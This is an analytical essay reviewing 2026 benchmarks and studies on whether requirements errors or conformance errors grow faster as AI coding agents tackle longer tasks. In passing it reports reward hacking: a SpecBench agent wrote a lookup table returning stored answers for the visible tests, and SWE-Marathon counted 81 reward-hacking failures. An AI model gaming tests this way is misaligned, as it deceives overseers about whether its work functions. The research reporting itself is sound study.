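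The new data came from 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, whose developers logged their working time and every defect they fixed. Requirements errors took a median of 13 minutes to resolve when developers caught them while reviewing the requirements, 10 minutes when testing single units of code, 33 minutes when testing the units together and 24 minutes when testing the whole system. The slowest tenth of fixes took at least 42 minutes for errors caught in the requirements review and at least 126 minutes for those caught in system testing. None of these differences was statistically significant, and all were far smaller than the increases of 37-fold and more in older reports.

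This is good evidence against a universal law, which is all Menzies and colleagues claim. The teams all used a process designed to catch problems early, and the median project had six people and lasted 61 days. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the old effect may persist in very large systems, or that modern tools and methods have reduced it elsewhere. Their measure of time per fix also hides some slow fixes, because it divides the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects found in it. A requirements error that took a long time to fix would look quick to fix if it were found with nine trivial ones.

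A more serious limit is that the data stop at delivery. A missing requirement that no one noticed until customers used the product never entered the logs, and the view is mainly about errors of that kind. The study still undermines the assumption that an error must take far more effort to fix simply because more work has been built on top of it. If an agent can rewrite a program in an hour, the rewriting may be easy, and most of the harm would come from what happened before anyone noticed the error.

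The study's median project added or changed about 4,200 lines of code and took about 271 person-days. Jones's "small" program of 100 function points has 5,300 lines of Java, so it was probably around a year's work for one person. The smallest projects in the comparisons between small and large human projects are therefore roughly as long as the longest tasks in the range from minutes to months. Applying these comparisons to agents' tasks means assuming that the same trend holds at much shorter lengths.

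### Why nobody can certify that the specification is right

Krentsel and colleagues argue that certifying that a specification matches what stakeholders want would require showing that it permits exactly the behaviour stakeholders would accept, in every situation in which the program will run.

Nobody can do this by recording the stakeholders' judgment of every situation in advance. Part of what people want is tacit, so they can judge a case in front of them more easily than they can state the rule behind the judgment. They also change what they want as they see the program work, as with the four-figure refund. And a complete list of situations would require knowing every condition in the world that might affect the result.

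The other way would be to build a model that predicts what the stakeholders would say. If it learns from past decisions, it can match all of them and still go wrong on a new case. Suppose a manager has approved a thousand refunds, all below $100. Those decisions fit both the rule "approve every refund" and the rule "approve refunds below $100 and ask about the rest". A model written as formal rules would have to capture the manager's tacit knowledge, reactions to unfamiliar cases and changes of mind. Krentsel and colleagues say this amounts to a "human simulator" for the task, which nobody knows how to build.

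The argument is convincing that nobody can prove a specification is good enough, but it does not establish how large the gap usually is. A specification can still be good enough for years. Krentsel and colleagues also do not claim that the gap widens with task length. Their argument applies to a ten-line function in a live payment system as well as to a project lasting months.

Their exceptions suggest that novelty may matter more than length. An agent speeding up an existing program can use the program's current behaviour as a reference, and so inherits many decisions people have already made. An agent building from scratch has to infer those decisions from the specification. A month spent speeding up old software could therefore leave fewer requirements open than a day spent on something new, although the old software may preserve mistakes or rules that no longer suit anyone.

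A forecast by Krentsel and colleagues comes closest to this view. They expect human judgment about requirements and realistic testing to become the two main bottlenecks as agents make software cheap to write. They argue that money can buy more computing power and better models, but not much more attention from the few people with the authority to say what is acceptable. They want agents to take over routine work such as sorting incidents and reading logs, so that those people can concentrate on ambiguities and trade-offs. They also warn that people who handle only the rare and difficult cases may lose the practice they need to handle them well.

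Proponents of this view do not expect more capable agents to remove the requirements bottleneck. Better agents will resolve the common, well-documented gaps on their own. The remaining gaps will tend to be rare or specific to one organization, and each further one may take more work to find. For example, an agent may know how deletion normally works in a storage system, but not whether a deleted file should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. It could not learn this from more examples of ordinary deletion, so it would have to ask.

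The forecast is plausible but untested. To test it, Krentsel and colleagues propose benchmarks that deliberately leave requirements out of the specification without telling the agent where the gaps are. The benchmarks would record how often agents ask a person for an answer and how much time and computing power they use. Running them on tasks of different lengths would also show whether longer tasks need more human decisions per hour of work, which the data from human projects cannot show.

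## The view that failures to meet the specification grow just as fast

As tasks get longer, requirements errors make up a larger share of errors only if they grow faster than conformance errors. On the second view, conformance errors grow at least as fast, so that share does not rise.

### Mistakes that accumulate over many steps

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents fail more often on longer tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). One rationale for it, in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a web version of the essay, is that a task consists of steps and a mistake at any of them could end the attempt. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it gets through 69 steps half the time and 138 steps a quarter of the time. Its success rate falls the way a radioactive sample decays,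 and its 50% horizon h is its half-life:

p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, as in METR's measure. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

METR grades agents against a fixed specification, so the failures in this model are mostly conformance errors. Each extra hour adds the same number of them on average. If requirements errors also occur at a steady rate per hour, they make up the same share of all errors for a task of any length.

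Ord meant the constant rate as a baseline and has since given it up. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a note from February 2026, accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The number λ sets the overall scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. A k of 1 gives a constant rate, and a k below 1 gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. For AI agents k was about 0.6, so a task ten times as long carries only about four times the accumulated risk of failure. This would favour the first view. If a one-hour task had one error of each kind on average, and requirements errors grew in proportion to task length, a ten-hour task would have ten requirements errors and about four conformance errors. Requirements errors would rise from 50% to 71% of the total.

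*5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* also cites the falling rate as a reason not to apply the constant-rate model naively. It adds that the time a person needs for a task may not be proportional to the number of steps an agent takes, and that a simple version of the constant-rate model cannot explain why AI models have different time horizons in different fields.

However, a curve fitted across many tasks can't show how the failure rate changes within a single task. Suppose that an agent never fails on half the tasks of every length, and that on the other half it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. It would then succeed on 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The success rate falls by less with each added hour, as if the agent became more reliable while it worked, but its hourly failure rate on any given task is constant. *Within-task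 hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. A second open model showed a larger drop, of 31.5 percentage points, between chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half of the drop in the second.

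This is fairly direct evidence for the second view, because the arithmetic requirements were indisputable and the error rate on identical steps still rose with the length of the task. But the models were small and the task was artificial, whereas a frontier agent on a software project can look up what it needs and test its work as it goes.

On more realistic tasks, one mistake by an agent makes others more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong as after a correct one. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Invalid actions were the most common errors, but most followed from earlier errors in reasoning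 or planning.

Rahman and colleagues counted a step as wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, so an agent that faithfully followed a prompt with a missing requirement would have made no mistake by their count. Their figures describe conformance errors almost by definition. But counting every wrong step would exaggerate the number of errors, because a single bad plan can produce dozens of wrong steps.

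Agents can also fail long tasks by using their time poorly, an explanation that *5 hypotheses* describes as neglected. An agent can write a simple function in one go, but to get the best result from an eight-hour machine learning experiment, it has to divide its remaining time and computing power among several ideas. Models are bad at judging how long their own work takes, and they often persist with a failing approach.

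### SpecBench and parts that do not work together

Long tasks also have more parts, which can each work alone but fail in combination. *SpecBench* (Bingchen Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

For each task, the agent receives a specification, some starter code and visible tests that each exercise a single feature. Held-out tests combine the same features. In a database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. Each program's score, called the evaluation gap, is the fraction of visible tests it passes minus the fraction of held-out tests it passes.

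On the database task, one agent's program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the code for grouping couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

The gap widened with the size of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (their summary gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Their fit has an R² of 0.21, so code size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Some small tasks had difficult interactions between features, and some large ones split neatly into modules.

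The held-out tests add no requirements, and a reference program for each task passes all of them, so failing one is a conformance error. Nearly every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so the gap is close to the fraction of held-out tests it failed. Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to connections between features, which grow in number faster than the features do. Possible conflicts between stakeholders' wants grow in a similar way.

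Part of the trend may come from having fewer tests relative to program size. Short tasks had 53 visible tests on average and long ones had 54, although the long programs were about nine times the size, so agents on long tasks got much less feedback per line of code. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. More tests helped where the agent could already do the work but didn't know something was wrong.

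SpecBench also measures task length in lines of code, not hours. If large programs take disproportionately long to write, as McConnell's productivity figures suggest, the gap would grow by less than 27 points for each tenfold increase in hours.

Deliberate cheating was rare, although Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking". In the clearest case of cheating, an agent asked for a C compiler wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

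Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the gaps are probably smaller now. It is unknown whether the gaps still widen with size at the same rate.

One case is harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler outside the benchmark, with a standard suite of more than 900 C programs as its target. The compiler passed that whole suite, but on SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted instead of rejecting, and the standard suite checks only valid programs. These are conformance errors if the specification was the C language, but if the developers had asked only for a compiler that passes the suite, the specification omitted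 a requirement.

### What went wrong on tasks of one to ten weeks

SpecBench shows a trend but does not measure time. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each of its 20 tasks would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, or roughly one to ten working weeks. The tasks include rewriting the cluster-management system Kubernetes in another programming language and building a working copy of the chat service Slack. Across 1,300 runs, no combination of model and agent software completed more than 30% of its attempts.

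To find out why, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failed runs on ten of the tasks. They excluded test system crashes and unclear cases, which left 526 failures. The last column of the table is an inference from their definitions, not one of their findings.

| Main cause | Failures | Share | Could it hide a requirements error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure (broken or wrong code) | 219 | 41.6% | Yes, if the agent had to guess something the instructions left open |
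| Timeout | 165 | 31.4% | Yes, because nobody told the agents the time limit |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% | Unlikely, because the agent tried to get around the task |
| Premature termination | 40 | 7.6% | Possibly, if the instructions were unclear about when the work was finished |
| Poor self-verification | 21 | 4.0% | Possibly, if the agent's tests left out something the instructions did not mention |

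Most of this looks like failure to follow the instructions. In one typical implementation failure, the agent misread the layout of a table of numbers, and its program worked on the default example but crashed on others. In 524 of the 526 failures, GPT-5.5 also found weaknesses in the agent's own testing. Agents could plausibly have caught many of the errors by testing more thoroughly.

The timeouts are less clear. Some were plainly the agent's fault. Long runs often repeated the same command, in one case 877 times in a row. But finishing on time was an unstated requirement. The limits ranged from two to ten hours, and an agent that doesn't know its limit can't plan for it. On a strict reading, up to 31% of the failures could involve a requirements error, although many of these agents might have run out of time even if they had known the limit.

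GPT-5.5 also flagged an incorrect assumption in 44% of the failures, usually as a contributing cause. An assumption can contradict the instructions, which makes it a conformance error, or fill a gap in them, which points to a requirements error. The published categories don't distinguish the two. GPT-5.5 started from 14 labels, including "context loss or requirement drift", but that label was merged into the five final categories.

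The analysis also leaves out all five copies of products such as Slack, where an outside user's judgment matters most. One Slack copy passed every check on its server, but new users couldn't get past the registration window. A second agent discovered this by trying to use the copy. Desai and colleagues had also revised or rejected tasks with ambiguous instructions before the experiment began. Both choices make requirements errors look rarer than they would be in ordinary work.

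The main limitation in judging growth is that there are no shorter tasks to compare these with. The table shows that conformance errors are common on tasks lasting weeks, but not whether they made up a larger or smaller share of the errors on tasks lasting an hour.

### When every requirement is on the table

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of error by controlling what the agent knew. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in which a user develops a feature in stages. In a drawing program, for instance, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, then for connecting lines that reroute when someone drags a shape. The second request adds a requirement, and from then on a line that stays in its old position is unfinished work.

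Twelve models attempted every task in three ways. When they received all the requirements at the start and worked in a single session, they completed 40.3% of the tasks. When the requirements arrived one stage at a time, they completed 51.6%. When the user also reported failures, they completed 64.1%. The final tests were the same in all three cases.

The agents failed on most of the tasks even with the full list of requirements. This first result is the strongest evidence that missing information was not the main obstacle. They did better when they received the requirements gradually, presumably because they could concentrate on one at a time and had more chances to revise their work.

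Later requirements also put earlier work at risk. When a request contained information the agent could not have had before, the agent implemented it correctly on the first attempt 77.3% of the time, but about a tenth of those successes left some other requirement unmet. Of the previously working behaviours that later tests rechecked, 11.4% broke. When a stage failed and the user reported the problem, the agent got everything working within two further attempts only 15.4% of the time.

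Feng and colleagues examined all 263 runs that still failed in the third setting. In 75.3% of them, the agent had either not tested the route a user would take to reach the feature or had tested a substitute. One agent, for example, checked an internal routine for merging settings while the live service kept using the old code. This figure describes the agents' testing, not the causes of failure. The most common primary causes were behaviour that did not match the request (70 runs), programs that would not build or run (69), new code that the user-facing program never called (57) and parts of a program that handled shared data inconsistently (39).

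None of the categories covered wrong or missing requirements. Any such errors would most likely be among the mismatches in behaviour, which include details that a loosely worded request may not specify, such as the wording of an error message or the order of results. Human reviewers had checked the requests against the tests, and other models' results can help show whether a particular request was at fault. GPT-6 Astra failed one task because it confused a worker process with the number that identifies it, but eight of the other eleven models passed, which suggests that the request was clear enough. This comparison can't be made for the nine tasks that every model failed, which account for 108 of the 263 failures.

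### Are large projects bundles of short tasks?

Agents on FeatureLoop did better when the work came in pieces. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, an early 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by an author who works at METR, starts from a similar idea about much larger projects. It argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the ones before it. An eight-hour task, such as making a simple browser game, is awkward to divide. A month-long project can have a design document and separate assignments, and a project that takes several person-years nearly always has both.

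Many large software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks, much as a school test with a hundred sums is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying out the pieces.

The post is about how capable agents may become and doesn't discuss kinds of error, but its argument implies that requirements errors wouldn't make up a larger share of the errors in longer projects. If a project is a bundle of similar tasks, each with the same average number of requirements and conformance errors, the whole project has the two kinds in the same proportions as each task. A year-long project would have more errors of both kinds than a two-week one, but the share of requirements errors would be the same. That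 share could grow with task length only among tasks too short to divide.

The author doubts that the extreme version is right. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that their lists of tasks do not capture. It might take two months just to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this sense to complete it.

Those two months would consist largely of writing specifications. If the manager agent leaves something out of a worker's instructions, the worker can follow them exactly and still produce a part that doesn't fit. This is a requirements error in the worker's task, but it is a conformance error in the whole project if the original specification covered the point. Dividing a project can therefore change how many errors of each kind a study would count, even if the finished software is the same.

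A further objection, which Newman drew from Scalyr, is that finishing one piece of a project can change what the others should be. Agents that keep good records could pass on what they learned, but someone with authority would still have to decide whether the project should change direction.

METR's results cannot settle the matter, because its task designers avoid long tasks that divide trivially into shorter ones. Its time horizons are therefore little evidence of how agents would do on bundles of short tasks.

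### What a fixed specification leaves out

SpecBench, SWE-Marathon and FeatureLoop all check programs against a settled specification. Requirements errors therefore either go undetected or count as faults in the task for its designers to fix. The results can show that conformance errors grow with the size of a task, as SpecBench's do, but not whether requirements errors grow more slowly.

FeatureLoop gives some indication of how much a first request can leave out. Of the 147 requirements that arrived after the opening request, 85 depended on information that the agent could not have found in the earlier conversation. When requirements arrived in stages without reports of failures, the agent's work passed the tests for the opening request in 551 of 732 runs, but that first version already did everything the user would eventually ask for in only 14 runs.

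The later requests were not necessarily requirements errors, since Feng and colleagues had planned the stages and some of the requests represent things a user would discover only by trying the software. But if a user had given the agent only the opening request and left it to work alone, the specification would have lacked those later requirements.

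## The view that requirements can be settled in advance or left to the agent

On the third view, a longer task need not involve more judgment about requirements, even if the user's opening request leaves a lot out. People can settle the requirements before the work begins, or leave the gaps to the agent, which can infer what they meant, ask them, or have another agent search the specification for ambiguities.

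Settling requirements in advance moves the judgment to an earlier stage. A month-long project may still need as many decisions, but if people make them all beforehand, the agent only has to carry them out, and its errors should mostly be conformance errors.

### Approving what must be demonstrated

In spec-driven development, a person writes out the full specification before handing the implementation to an agent. Sion and April propose adding a second document, the Verification Contract, which lists what someone must demonstrate before the stakeholders accept the result. For each requirement, the contract gives claims that a test could refute and the evidence each claim needs.

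Their sample contract includes the requirement that users can read only the documents they own. One of its claims is that no request by one user returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a list, a search or an export. The evidence must include tests that catch every deliberately broken version of the access checks. The contract also lists a question that the specification doesn't answer: "may an administrator read all documents?" An agent can draft the contract, but a person approves it before any code is written.

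This suits long tasks because the contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code. Larger systems have more requirements, so people still have more to approve, but far less than if they read the program. Sion and April have not tested the contract, because the agents in their experiment worked directly from specifications.

A contract is useful only if the checks match its claims, and agents often write checks that don't. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. Each task consisted of one written requirement, the project's code and a reference program that met the requirement. The agent had to write checks for the requirement and scenarios in which to run them.

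Zhong and colleagues then ran the checks on the reference program, on a version altered to violate the requirement, and on versions that differed only in ways the requirement allows. They counted checks as faithful if the checks rejected the violating version and accepted all the others. They also repeated 100 of the tasks with the violating version as the agent's reference, and the last column of the table shows those results.

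| Agent's model | Caught the violation | Rejected a correct program | Faithful checks | Faithful checks on 100 tasks, with a correct and then a violating reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 65%, then 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 52%, then 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 52%, then 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 68%, then 39% |

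No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. When a check rejects a correct program, the agent has in effect added a requirement that nobody stated. Someone who approves a contract and lets an agent write the checks may therefore still get a program shaped by requirements the agent added. Zhong and colleagues kept only violations that the projects' existing tests had missed, which made the violations hard to catch but does not explain why checks rejected correct programs.

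### Existing software as the specification

Requirements are easiest to settle when the task is to copy an existing program. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild 200 programs from the executable file and its documentation. An agent that doesn't know how the program should treat an odd input can run the original and see. The Kubernetes rewrite in SWE-Marathon is a similar task. Such tasks can take a person weeks and still leave few requirements open, which makes them the best examples for this view.

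Describing a program in full is much more work than pointing to it. For their benchmark, Peng and colleagues took 480 open-source projects, averaging about 35,500 lines of code, and wrote a requirements document for each from its tested behaviour. Although they had the working programs, they still checked each draft by having Claude Opus 4.8 build the software from it. They examined the failures, corrected any omitted or misstated requirements and faulty tests, and repeated the process until everything agreed. The finished documents averaged about 6,800 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words.

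Copying also preserves mistakes. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a reference program that violated the written requirement. They did not say the program was faulty, but told the agents to follow the requirement instead of the program. The share of faithful checks still fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. When the reference program failed checks they had written themselves, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the checks were wrong. A stakeholder who wants a copy of an old system without its mistakes therefore has to make a requirements decision and say which behaviours are mistakes.

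### The cost of writing everything down

Most new projects have no original to copy, so someone has to write the specification. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, a Google DeepMind study, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to each choose a project that would take a few months. Each participant spent 20 minutes describing the project for a human colleague and 20 minutes describing it for an AI system. The specifications averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

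Participants gave colleagues a "compass", meaning a goal and some reasons to care about it. They gave the AI "railway tracks", which included output templates, lists of approved sources and points at which it had to stop and report. They expected the AI to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. For example, one software engineer feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, but would trust a colleague to see that ease of maintenance mattered more.

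The study suggests that specifying a task for an AI takes about twice as much writing, but it does not show that an AI needs the extra detail. Nobody ran the specifications, and the participants all worked at one institution and imagined models of the GPT-5 generation. Much of the extra text also described how the AI should work rather than what the result should be.

The study probably understates how much work a complete specification takes. The participants' 346-word descriptions of months of work were much closer in length to the deliberately vague requests in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, at about 200 words, than to the complete documents. The 20-minute time limit partly explains this, but a person who wants to settle everything in advance has to write far more than these experienced users did, and has to know what to write. The participants wanted an AI that would question their goals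 and point out ambiguities before it started.

### Which gaps agents can fill, and which they notice

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, points out that an unstated requirement does no harm if the writer and the reader share the background that makes it obvious. An agent's training supplies some of that background. To find out how much, Pu, Lee and colleagues deleted details from well-specified tasks in *LHAW* (2026) and had agents attempt the incomplete versions.

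Pu and colleagues made 233 incomplete versions of 13 office tasks in a simulated company. Agents always succeeded on 15, sometimes succeeded on 54 and always failed on 146. The other 18 had become different but legitimate tasks. These results understate how well agents infer missing details in ordinary work, because the researchers favoured details that seemed important and hard to guess when choosing what to withhold. They also found that vague wording can be worse than an omission, because agents given a phrase such as "the file" often made a confident wrong guess, whereas a missing detail sometimes prompted them to ask.

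An agent that can't infer a detail has to notice that it is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps in each of 300 database and software tasks. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying what counts as quick. When given all the information, the four models solved 86 to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, the best results were about 40% on the database tasks and about 10% on the software tasks.

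Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% from the task description alone. This makes it hard to settle the requirements by reading the specification beforehand, however carefully, but it is less of a problem if the agent can explore before it builds.

The agent had to resolve every gap before it could solve a task in this benchmark. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all of them 41% of the time in a task with four gaps and 11% of the time in a task with ten. Longer tasks that contain more gaps would then fail more often because of requirements errors, even if the agent were equally good at resolving each gap.

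Pu and colleagues have some evidence against such compounding. On one set of tool-use tasks, they removed either one or two pieces of information and let agents ask a simulated user questions. Four of the five models did slightly better with two pieces missing than with one. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 81% of the tasks with two missing and 74% with one. Perhaps a prompt is more obviously incomplete when it lacks two pieces. But the tasks with two pieces missing were not any longer, and a month-long project is likely to have far more than two gaps.

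How often agents ask questions also depends on what they are told about the user. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, and the answers helped it less. Training can make agents better at asking. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information, and it improved at asking and at completing tasks, including in the domain left out of its training.

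### How much the answers help

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic of these experiments in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask unlimited questions of a simulated client who had the complete requirements. It then wrote the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing all the tests on 67% of the tasks.

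Li and colleagues also tested two of the cheaper models under other conditions. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model passed every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions while coding | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions first closed more than half of the gap between the incomplete request and the complete requirements. But missing information still accounted for about half of the remaining failures, so by this measure requirements errors were about as common as conformance errors on these jobs. Luna failed 51 tasks after asking questions and would have failed only 25 with the complete requirements. For Flash, the figures were 61 and 29. Some of the missing information was mundane, such as how to start the program or how to format its output,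 so the experiment probably exaggerates how much agents lack the client's judgment about what matters.

The agents stopped asking questions too soon. They could ask any number of questions, but by the end of a typical conversation the client had fully explained only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem, as the agents later wrongly described 3 to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

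Agents also have to combine the answers they get. When Peng and colleagues appended every available answer to the vague request in their benchmark, so that the agent didn't have to ask anything, four of the six models still did worse than with the complete requirements document. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74% of the hidden requirements by asking and Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 70%, but Claude passed slightly more tests. A coherent specification written in advance therefore has some advantage over the same facts collected through questions.

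The best time to ask depends on what is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a piece of information and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they never learned the goal, 78% if they learned it a tenth of the way through and 50% if they learned it at 30%. By 70%, learning the goal no longer helped. Early on, learning of missing data sources helped less than learning the goal, but it remained slightly useful until about halfway. On software repairs, learning of a missing rule still helped near the end. The samples were small, with as few as five combinations of task and model for some kinds of information.

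Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide for themselves whether and when to ask about goals, and none asked early enough. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and the result is weak evidence of how often agents ask in ordinary use.

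An agent can look into a task before asking its early questions. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, agents could inspect their files both before the first question and between questions. They did worse when they could also write code between questions, perhaps because they mixed up old assumptions with new answers. This favours a period of exploring and asking before the agent builds anything.

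### A second agent that reads the specification

The agent that builds the software may also be the wrong one to look for gaps in the specification. Sion and April's experiment with 46 planted faults gives some evidence of this. They used three services, each with a specification of ten requirements, and ran everything five times.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught 85.1% of the faults with its own tests. A fresh copy of the same model, verifying without seeing the builder's conversation, caught 95.4%. It worked first from the specification alone and then from the code as well. It did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on the other 34. A fresh verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5, caught 85.1%, the same as the builder. With only one pair of models, the study can't separate the effect of provider from that of model ability.

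This result is mostly about verification, but the verifiers also found gaps in the specifications. When they worked from the specification alone, they reported at least one open question in 91% of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one service, which handled documents and payments. One was whether the service should ignore capitalization in alphabets beyond basic English. Another was whether an empty label could identify a payment. The verifier that saw only the specification raised the first in four of its five runs and the second in three. Neither the builder nor a verifier that had the code from the start ever raised either question. Such questions may be harder to notice in code because the code already implements an answer to each one.

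The search was incomplete. No agent in any run asked whether an administrator may read all documents, although Sion and April considered the question important enough to include in their sample contract.

Verifiers also settled some open questions without flagging them. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of their tests wrongly failed a correct program, mostly because the tests required behavior that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that a computer can't encode. Even so few faulty tests matter, because one failed test is enough to stop a release. If every test had counted, the same-model verifier that used both the specification and the code would have blocked the correct program in 8 of 15 cases. Second readers therefore create some requirements work as well as saving it, since a person would have had to decide in each case whether the test or the program was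 right.

### Preferences that nobody has written down

In all the experiments on questions, simulated users answered from a complete, fixed list of requirements, so every good question had a right answer. This assumption favours the view, because real stakeholders may not know the answer. Li and colleagues also left out design work that was hard to judge objectively.

The strongest objection to this view is Krentsel and colleagues' point about tacit preferences. A system that correctly predicts every past judgment can still be wrong about a new case. Suppose a manager has approved a thousand refunds, all below $100. An agent could not learn from more refunds of that size what to do with a larger one. It could ask, but only if it recognized that the amount raised a question, and the manager might have to see the case before deciding.

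The objection also applies to specifications written in advance, since the manager may not have thought to set a limit. But such a case may never arise in many tasks.

A natural reply is that human contractors can't read their clients' minds either. Krentsel and colleagues themselves cite the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract can cover every contingency, yet companies still commission software from strangers. In the conversations behind the Upwork tasks, Li and colleagues found that an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the other 31% came up later. The clients had not settled everything in advance, and they still paid thousands of dollars for the work. It would be unreasonable to demand that agents avoid all requirements errors when contractors don't.

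The comparison has limits, because people bring context that the specification leaves out. Krentsel and colleagues list knowledge of the organization, experience shared with the stakeholders and professional common sense. They expect a human expert would have rejected a key-value store that kept no values, however fast it was. Agents have broad knowledge from training and can learn about a particular organization, but nobody can yet rely on them to apply that knowledge when the specification doesn't cover something. A new contractor may also lack some of this context, and none of these experiments gave the same incomplete tasks to people.

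Contractors can also stay in touch with the client throughout the job, which is how the last 31% of the requirements came out. Li and colleagues let two models keep asking questions while they coded, and both did much worse than when they asked everything first. Until agents can take in late answers without losing track of earlier ones, the example of human contractors supports leaving requirements to an agent mainly on jobs where few new requirements are likely to emerge late.

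## What the share measures and how it can rise without more requirements errors

The three views differ on whether requirements take up a growing share of long tasks, but "share" can refer to errors, working time or the time people spend supervising agents. One of these shares can rise while another falls, and any of them can rise without anyone making more requirements errors.

### Errors, working time and supervision

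The error share is the number of requirements errors divided by the total number of requirements and conformance errors. The share of working time is the fraction of all time worked, by people and agents, that goes into deciding what the result should be. The share of supervision time is the fraction of human hours on the task that goes into writing, checking and correcting the specification.

An error count is a poor guide to time spent unless one also knows how long each error takes to resolve. Suppose a task has nine conformance errors, which the agent fixes on its own in a few minutes, and one requirements error, which takes the stakeholders an hour to resolve. Requirements errors are then 10% of the errors but take up all of the supervision time. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of METR's time-horizon paper, one of its main authors similarly argued that an AI that needs half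 as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

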